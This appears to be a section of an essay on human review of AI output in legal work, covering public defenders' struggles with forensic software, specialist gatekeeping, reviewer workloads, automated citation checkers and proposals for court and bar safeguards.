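Something similar could happen in a law firm. Suppose the partners think an AI score for a lawsuit's chances is useless, but enter it on every file to satisfy the innovation committee while privately relying on their own judgement. Two years later, the committee sees a score on every file, concludes that everybody uses it, and requires a minimum score before the firm takes a case. The partners now need to persuade the people who run the model, despite two years of records suggesting that they agreed with it.

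The study is only indirect evidence about oversight, because salespeople don't certify documents to a court and the change concerned how the organisation understood its customers, not how anyone caught errors. But it gives a reason to distrust usage statistics, since lawyers who use a tool may agree with it or be quietly resisting it. A firm that wants to know whether its lawyers accept a tool has to find out whether they would defend its results.

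### Public defenders and forensic software

Public defenders have a professional duty to test the evidence against their clients, but other people control the software that produces some of it. For *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt*, Jin and Salehi (2024) interviewed 13 public defenders and four specialists who had worked with defenders. They asked about facial recognition, systems that detect gunshots, and programs that analyse DNA mixed from several people.

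A defender may not find out that software was involved. Some interviewees believed that the police had concealed their use of facial recognition and disclosed only that a witness had picked the client out of a set of photographs. In DNA cases, the laboratory's report might state a result in wording that only a specialist would recognise as coming from a program.

Defenders who did find out met further obstacles. Companies refused to release details of their programs, calling them trade secrets. Police often described a facial recognition match as an investigative lead. Because prosecutors did not introduce the match at trial, defenders could not get a hearing for a judge to decide whether it was reliable enough to use as evidence. When a defender came close to a serious challenge, prosecutors sometimes withdrew the software evidence or offered a favourable plea deal. This helped the client,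 but the next defender still did not know whether the software worked.

The DNA programs show why it matters who runs a tool. Each program compares two explanations of a sample, for instance that the DNA came from the defendant and two strangers, or from three strangers. Some interviewees said that laboratories typically ran only the comparison the prosecution proposed. A defender might want to know how the result would change if the sample also contained DNA from a relative of the defendant. She often had to ask the same laboratory, which might tell the prosecutor and so reveal her strategy.

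Judges have the formal power to exclude unreliable evidence, but the defenders said judges often didn't question the software. The defenders thought some judges regarded machines as objective, deferred to police and prosecutors, or couldn't follow the statistics. If they are right, the developers and laboratories in practice decided what counted as reliable, even though those judges kept the authority to decide.

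This differs from the law firm example because the control comes from ownership, secrecy and procedure. Where secrecy causes the loss of control, training may only help reviewers understand more precisely what they aren't allowed to check. For example, it would help defenders recognise a DNA program's results in a report, but it would not get them the program's code or a hearing.

The interviews also provide the best example of unofficial experts who help their colleagues. Some defenders act as go-betweens, explaining technical analysis to other lawyers and legal needs to analysts. One coordinated much of the office's forensic work, although it wasn't part of the job, and was trying to create a formal position for it. These go-betweens started out much like the associate, but their help lets other defenders challenge evidence they would otherwise have had to accept, so an unofficial expert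 doesn't have to reduce colleagues' say.

Jin and Salehi caution that their findings may not apply to defenders throughout the country. They also did not interview judges, prosecutors, police or laboratory staff, who might describe the same events differently. The obstacles are credible because several defenders reported them independently, but the interviews can't show how common they are.

### Isn't this just specialisation?

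Professionals rely on specialists all the time, and clients are usually better off for it. A surgeon doesn't recalculate the anaesthetist's doses, and a divorce lawyer doesn't redo the forensic accountant's work. An associate who has seen several hundred of a tool's mistakes will probably recognise the next one sooner than a colleague who has seen five. If every lawyer had to review AI output alone, much of the work would fall to people with little idea what to look for.

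Artigliere and colleagues accept much of this, though they want every lawyer to have basic competence with AI. They say responsible use may require advice from technologists, and that lawyers need to exercise informed oversight but don't need technical mastery. American ethics guidance also allows lawyers to draw on other people's expertise. So oversight hasn't failed merely because some people know more than others, or because their colleagues ask them for help.

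However, a forensic accountant has a recognised qualification and writes a report that gives her reasons, and the other side can hire its own accountant to challenge it. Even a lawyer with no accounting training can notice that two experts disagree, or that one of them has avoided a question. The associate's colleagues have none of these aids, and nobody is paid to look for flaws in her checklist, so they can't easily tell whether she is good at the job.

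A common checklist can also lead everyone to make the same mistake. If 40 lawyers each use their own method, some will remember to look for missing precedents. If they all follow a checklist that leaves out this step, omissions may get through in every practice group. The checklist may still reduce the total number of errors, but it removes the differences between lawyers' methods that would have exposed the gap.

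The specialist's field also matters. Someone who knows the tool well can predict that it will misquote old cases, but she may not know that the state's highest court changed the law on landlords' duties last year. A housing lawyer who has barely used the tool would notice at once if it left out that change. The mammography experiment described earlier supports this distinction, since its very experienced radiologists did best when the AI was wrong. A firm that leaves the whole review to its AI expert may lose the legal knowledge needed to catch the hardest errors.

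It is still unclear whether specialist review is safer overall, because none of these sources compares the share of errors caught by a few specialists with the share caught by ordinary professionals who review their own work.

### Telling delegation from gatekeeping

Relying on a specialist can be good or bad, and an employer needs to be able to tell which. The cases above lead to four tests for this.

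| Test | Legitimate delegation | Gatekeeping |
|---|---|---|
| Formal mandate | The employer appointed the specialist and wrote down what she may decide | Colleagues defer to her because nobody else knows the tool |
| Accountability | She answers for her choice of tools and checks, and someone reviews those choices | Only the person who signs answers for an error |
| Route to object | The signer can get a second opinion or hold the document back | The signer can only ask the specialist to think again |
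| Knowledge left with the signer | The signer can explain what the review covered and what it left out | The signer knows only that the document passed |

The associate's arrangement fails all four. If the firm responded by making her its head of AI, with a job description, she would have a mandate, but the partner still couldn't judge her checklist or go to anyone else about it. Without other changes, the title might even make it harder for him to object, because he would be challenging official policy.

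The intelligence officers had a mandate to explain the predictions, but it probably didn't cover replacing them. Their managers could reject a recommendation but didn't know enough about the software to have a reason to. Electronic discovery specialists usually work under a contract, so they have a mandate and answer to whoever hired them. If Artigliere and colleagues are right, the trial lawyer has lacked knowledge in that arrangement. New York's court system does better on the first and third tests, since its technology division has formal authority to approve AI products and a judge may still forbid using an approved product for a particular task.

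The knowledge test deserves the most attention because a partner who can't see anything wrong with a review won't hold back the brief, even if he has the right to. Signers don't need to know as much as the specialist, but they do need to know the limits of what she checked. A firm can test this by asking each signer what kinds of error the checklist would miss. If nobody mentions missing precedents, the firm has found a gap in the checklist that its signers don't know about.

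### When the specialists have too much to read

Delegation that passes all four tests can still fail if reviewers don't have enough time. Amir, Chriki and Omer (2024), in *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services*, argue that requiring lawyers to review AI legal services raises costs and creates bottlenecks, and that reviewers with too much to read may grow complacent or miss critical errors. They want liability insurance to replace much of this review. They don't measure reviewers' workloads, but simple arithmetic shows how a bottleneck forms.

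Suppose an organisation produces 100 AI-drafted documents a day and each needs 30 minutes of review, for a total of 50 hours. Four specialist reviewers working eight hours each have only 32 hours. If they spend 30 minutes on each document, they finish 64 a day and leave 36. After 20 working days, 720 documents are waiting, which is more than two weeks of work for the whole team even if no new ones arrive. If they instead try to read all 100 each day, they have about 19 minutes for each.

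Because documents have to queue for specialist review, somebody will decide which get a full review, which get a quick look and which go out unchecked. That person gains considerable power over how the organisation checks its AI. A lawyer with a filing due at five o'clock may then have to plead to be moved up the queue or sign a document the specialists never reviewed.

The organisation could hire more specialists or have the lawyers who sign the documents check them first. Suppose every document contains one serious error. Specialists catch 80% of errors in the documents they read, and the signing lawyers catch 50%.

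| Arrangement | Hours of review a day | Documents reviewed | Errors caught, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four specialists; the rest go out unread | 32 | 64 | 51 |
| Seven specialists | 50 | 100 | 80 |
| Each lawyer checks her own documents | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| Each lawyer checks her own; four specialists then recheck 64 | 82 | 100 | 76 |

Four specialists catch only one more error than the ordinary lawyers do. They are much better at finding errors in what they read, but four of them can't read everything, and this cancels out almost all of their advantage. Specialist review is clearly safer only when there are enough specialists, and it takes at least seven to read everything.

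Combining the two groups takes the most time and catches slightly fewer errors than seven specialists would. But it lets the people who sign keep practising and seeing what the tool gets wrong, so they are better able to object when a specialist's checklist misses something.

The figure of 76 is optimistic, however, because it assumes that specialists catch 80% of the errors the lawyers missed, which are probably the harder ones. It also assumes that lawyers read just as carefully when they expect someone else to read after them. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, a partner skimmed a motion because a colleague had already reviewed it, which shows that relying on another reader can make a lawyer less careful.

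## What could spread the capacity to review more widely?

An organisation whose specialists have too much to read can hire more of them, help ordinary reviewers catch more errors, or reduce the number of errors in the documents they review. Shared tests of AI tools would give reviewers information about errors, automated checkers would help find them, and education would add to reviewers' knowledge. Changes to drafting and filing would make careful review routine. Reviewers would still need authority from their employer or the law to reject a document.

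### Shared evidence about errors

Williams wants lawyers and computing researchers to build a shared system that measures how often AI tools fail at particular legal tasks. They would divide legal work into tasks small enough to measure, such as checking a quotation. For each task, they would run the tools on public problems with reference answers, publish the failure rates, and repeat the tests whenever a tool or the law changed. They would report each result with the tool's version, the jurisdiction and the kind of document, because a tool's failure rate on clean ten-page contracts poorly predicts its failure rate on a scanned 500-page record.

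Public tests rarely match a firm's own files, so Williams also wants software that lets a firm run the same tests on private documents without exposing them. Each user would set her own threshold for errors, since a lawyer can tolerate more mistakes in an exploratory memo than in a filed brief.

The main advantage of sharing review results is a larger sample. To be 95% confident that a tool makes a serious error in fewer than 1% of its summaries, someone has to check about 300 summaries and find no serious errors, assuming errors are independent. A lawyer who checks ten a month would need two and a half years, and the publisher would probably change the tool several times in that time. Thirty such lawyers could pool their results and finish in a month. They would have to agree on what counts as a serious error, but they could share their counts without sharing any client's documents.

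No study appears to have directly tested whether published error rates help lawyers catch more errors. The closest evidence is the traffic-light trial described earlier, in which AI-trained physicians also saw the model's benchmark accuracy, but that figure may have contributed little to their better scores.

Independent figures would at least help buyers assess sellers' claims. *Legal RAG Hallucinations* quotes Lexis as promising "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". But a linked citation can lead to a real case that doesn't support the answer, as when Lexis+ AI cited a decision in support of a rule that the decision had overruled.

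Publishing test results for free would spread control, because a small firm could question a vendor or an in-house expert using the same figures a large firm has. But whoever writes the reference answers partly decides what counts as correct legal work, and Williams leaves open who would maintain those answers and settle disagreements. Existing test software also requires technical skill, so large firms would benefit first unless somebody makes it easier to use.

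### How document review became measurable

Technology-assisted review provides an example of this kind of evidence. Its two standard measures are recall, the share of all relevant documents that the software finds, and precision, the share of its selections that are relevant. If software sorts 100,000 emails into relevant and irrelevant piles, for example, lawyers can estimate both measures by reading a random sample from each pile.

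| Pile | Emails | Sample read | Relevant in sample | Estimated relevant in pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected by the software | 12,000 | 400 | 300 | 9,000 |
| Rejected by the software | 88,000 | 800 | 10 | 1,100 |

The lawyers read a sample of 1,200 of the 100,000 emails. The software had selected 400 of the emails in the sample, and 300 of those were relevant, so its precision is 75%. It found about 9,000 of an estimated 10,100 relevant emails, so its recall is about 89%. The recall estimate depends on only ten emails, so the true recall could plausibly be from 82% to 94%.

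Reviewers can't check a memo for omitted precedents the way they check an email search, by sampling the documents it rejected. Errors can also have more serious consequences: a court may accept a search that misses a tenth of the relevant emails, but citing a single invented case can lead to sanctions.

Statistical methods can measure how often an AI tool makes a given error, though Williams argues that they don't apply because each generated document is unique. Researchers could give a tool 200 legal questions with known answers and count how many of its memos omit a controlling case. A lawyer couldn't use the resulting rate to judge whether a particular memo is sound, but she could use it to decide how carefully to check. Williams's own proposal for failure rates by task depends on this kind of counting. The larger obstacle is the cost of having experts write the 200 answers and keep them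 current.

### Automated citation checking

Some checking can be left to software. Liu and colleagues scored their citation checkers on recall, the share of errors they caught, and precision, the share of their warnings that were right. In the first version of the study, *Benchmarking Legal Hallucination Detection*, the best agent used GPT-5 and found 82.8% of the errors, but only 47.6% of its warnings were right. The later version retested that agent and added a second, Claude Code running Opus 4.8.

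| Later version of the study | GPT-5 agent | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Invented cases found | 100% | 93.5% |
| Mismatched case names found | 100% | 83.8% |
| Wrong page numbers found | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Altered quotations found | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Misdescribed cases found | 83.2% | 66.4% |
| All errors found (recall) | 84.4% | 62.8% |
| Warnings that were right (precision) | 40.8% | 76.1% |

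The GPT-5 agent found every invented case but missed about one in six misdescribed cases, which Liu and colleagues consider the errors most likely to distort a legal outcome. Claude Code raised far fewer false alarms but missed more errors of every kind. Over a third of the GPT-5 agent's misses in three of the categories occurred because it reached its 30-step limit. This is worrying for long briefs, because the test excerpts had a median of only two citations each.

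False alarms would probably be a bigger problem in practice, because the researchers put errors in half of the brief excerpts and real briefs probably contain fewer. Suppose a checker catches 84% of false citations and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. If 250 of 1,000 citations are false, about three-quarters of its warnings will be correct. If only 20 are false, about one warning in seven will be correct, and a busy lawyer may start to ignore them.

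Limited access to case law caused some of the mistakes. The agents relied heavily on CourtListener, a free non-profit database, and a fifth of the opinions they retrieved had no usable text or lacked page numbers. The test also included 132 correct citations that a database lookup couldn't find. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 65.9% of these, GPT-5 25% and Claude Code about 11%. A lawyer with a Westlaw subscription can usually dismiss such a warning quickly, but a tenant without one may delete a good case from her argument.

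An ordinary chatbot is a poor substitute for a citation checker that uses a database. *LegalCiteBench* tested 21 language models without access to outside sources and found that even the strongest had great difficulty recalling exact citations. A self-represented litigant therefore gains little assurance from asking a chatbot whether the citations it gave are real.

Companies already sell lawyers software that checks briefs for errors. In The Daily Record's *As AI hallucinations hit court filings*, the founder of one such company, Clearbrief, says that about 70% of the top 20 firms in an industry ranking use its product. The co-founder of another, CiteSentinel, recalls that almost every lawyer he consulted wanted to run its software on opponents' briefs rather than their own. These tools may therefore expose more errors in court while mostly helping the side that can already afford careful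 review.

The same article describes a Maryland firm that researched its cases in Westlaw, then edited the briefs with a closed AI system. The lawyers said the editing introduced errors, and the judge complained of "rampant citation issues". A firm should therefore run its checker after the last edit, even if someone verified every citation in an earlier draft.

With better checking software, people need less skill to find invented cases, but not to find missing precedents. The study's five error types don't include omissions, and CourtListener doesn't show whether a case is still good law. People also have to decide which warnings are right. The greatest risk is that a reviewer assumes a draft with no warnings is sound and stops looking for what the software can't detect.

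### Free case law and checks by the court

Public institutions could supply some of the resources that small firms and self-represented litigants lack. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, propose free public access to all legal opinions in their official format, with page numbers. The federal courts' records system charges by the page, and commercial providers may charge up to $100 per search.

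Canada does better because its lawyers' regulators maintain CanLII, a free database with generally complete coverage of cases since 2001. A Canadian tribunal could therefore say that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII". A database like this would help human reviewers immediately, but CanLII doesn't allow access by automated agents, so free checkers can't use it.

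Liu and colleagues also suggest that courts screen documents for false citations at or before filing. Ideally, filers would see the warnings first and have a few days to respond, because some warnings will be wrong and filers may need help to prove it. The court would gain some power over what reaches a judge, but everyone would get the same check, whatever they could afford. Liu and colleagues also want court guides for self-represented litigants to explain false citations and possible sanctions, and to offer accessible tools for checking citations.

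### Safeguards in drafting and filing

Many lawyers who file invented cases already know that they should have checked them. Artigliere argues in *From Training to Execution* that they failed to do so under pressure, so more instruction won't solve the problem on its own. He is a former pilot and points out that trained pilots still use checklists because memory is unreliable in complex work. He wants software to prompt lawyers to verify sources, firms to require review before filing, and courts and bar associations to set minimum standards.

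His main example is the practice of the litigator Rose Hunter Jones. Associates who use AI to help develop a brief must write a short memo listing the materials, prompts and verification steps. They also certify that they checked each citation against its source for accuracy and context. Jones discourages long strings of citations because the supervising lawyer has to verify them all. If each citation takes six minutes to check, cutting a brief from 40 citations to 20 would save two hours.

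These safeguards provide institutional support by making checks routine and leaving a record of them. Artigliere's evidence is professional experience and the comparison with aviation, not a trial. An associate could still certify 40 checks she never made, so her supervisor should open a few of the cited cases. Whoever designs the steps also decides what everyone looks for, as with the associate's checklist earlier, and this concentrates control unless reviewers can add steps.

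A different safeguard, called cognitive forcing, makes people pause or commit to their own judgement before they see the AI's recommendation. In experiments that *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises, it reduced automation bias in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations of the AI's advice did. Across five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone.

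But three forcing measures failed to reduce bias in an experiment where 373 participants judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. They failed particularly among people with a low "need for cognition", who are less inclined towards effortful thinking. A firm therefore shouldn't assume that a pop-up asking for the reviewer's opinion will make her think harder.

Listing the authorities they expect to find before reading an AI memo could help lawyers notice what it omits. A housing lawyer could spend ten minutes on such a list. If it includes the state high court's latest ruling and the memo doesn't, she will notice. This takes much less time than redoing the research, but it works only if she knows the field. A firm could test it by giving two groups of lawyers the same incomplete memo and asking only one group to write a list first.

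Another common proposal is to add a second reader. Suppose the first reader catches 12 of 20 errors. If the second catches 60% of the remaining eight, the total rises to about 17. But the remaining errors are probably harder to find, and if the second reader catches only two, the total is 14. The two readers will probably do better with different tasks, such as one checking the citations while the other looks for missing law. For a lawyer who practises alone, a bar association or another practitioner would have to supply the second reader.

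### Baseline competence or accountable specialists?

Artigliere and colleagues argue that every lawyer and judge needs basic competence with AI. They say leaving electronic discovery to specialists worked, though imperfectly, because the software only retrieved and organised documents. Generative AI also summarises evidence and frames arguments, so a lawyer who leaves it to a specialist gives up part of her legal judgement. If AI remains a niche specialty, they expect the gap in competence to become entrenched.

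Their 2026 roadmap has four parts:

- **Education.** Law schools would teach AI in core courses such as evidence and civil procedure, and practice courses could require students to document how they verified AI-assisted memos. Bar exams would test whether candidates understand the risks.
- **Judicial oversight.** Judges would receive training and could ask early in a case how each side uses AI, and whether one side's technical advantage affects fairness.
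- **Incentives.** Firms would reward accuracy instead of volume, and build verification into training and staff evaluation.
- **Coordination.** Courts and professional bodies would agree on shared principles without prescribing particular tools.

The roadmap would spread control by giving people outside the best-equipped firms knowledge and some institutional support. Its evidence is weaker than its reasoning, because the evidence comes largely from the Minnesota experiment discussed earlier and the roadmap includes no proposal to measure whether reviewers catch more errors. A bar exam could measure this by having candidates review a memo with planted mistakes. That would still reach only new lawyers, so the rest of the profession would need a similar exercise in continuing education.

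The case for specialists is that AI tools change too quickly for every lawyer to keep up. A specialist who tests each new version can warn 40 colleagues about a fault they would otherwise discover one at a time. Williams has doubts about today's specialists, but he thinks the legal system needs both better evidence and experts who can apply it.

Tool experts and practitioners in a field tend to notice different errors, so it makes sense to train everyone enough to question a specialist's check and look for omissions, and to leave detailed testing of tools to specialists. Those specialists need a written mandate and someone who reviews their choices, or they may gain the informal power described earlier. A bar association could employ specialists for lawyers in small practices, who can't afford their own.

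### Should institutions have to show that oversight works?

Ben Green makes a more demanding proposal in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that people often can't provide the oversight that policies expect of them, and that promising it can make a faulty system seem acceptable. He would therefore require a government agency to produce evidence that its form of oversight works before relying on it, and let the public review that evidence before the agency adopts the algorithm.

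Suppose a benefits agency wants caseworkers to check AI recommendations. It could first give them a realistic workload with planted errors and publish their catch rate. If they caught only 30%, the agency couldn't cite their review as an adequate safeguard. It might then give them more time, use the tool for fewer decisions or abandon it. Green's proposal doesn't directly provide any of the capacity conditions, but it gives the agency a strong reason to provide those its staff lack. It also shifts some control from the agency to the public. Green wrote about governments, so applying his idea to law firms would extend it.

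Such a requirement could delay useful tools, especially for people who can't afford a lawyer. Artigliere and colleagues cite a field study in which 90% of legal aid professionals with free access to AI tools reported some gain in productivity, and 75% intended to keep using them. If these self-reports are roughly right, a delay would leave some clients without help. Liu and colleagues worry that sanctions may lead self-represented litigants to give up AI altogether if they have no reliable way to check its citations.

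The harm from a delay depends on what people would have without the tool. Suppose 1,000 tenants a year face eviction in one court, and 400 of them file a valid answer. If a court chatbot would raise that to 600, a year's delay would mean 200 fewer valid answers. If it would mislead tenants and lower the number to 300, the delay would mean 100 more. The court can't know which is true without a test, so the objection to Green's proposal depends on the kind of evidence he wants institutions to produce. Williams similarly wants his shared system to compare each tool with the help people already have.

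The court could shorten the delay by offering the chatbot to a randomly chosen half of tenants for three months and having a lawyer review each answer before the filing deadline. The lawyer's review matters because research cited by Williams indicates that the risks of legal AI fall most heavily on the litigants least able to judge its output. An insurer whose doctors already review claims has much less reason to object to waiting, because patients can still get decisions while it tests whether those doctors catch the system's mistakes.
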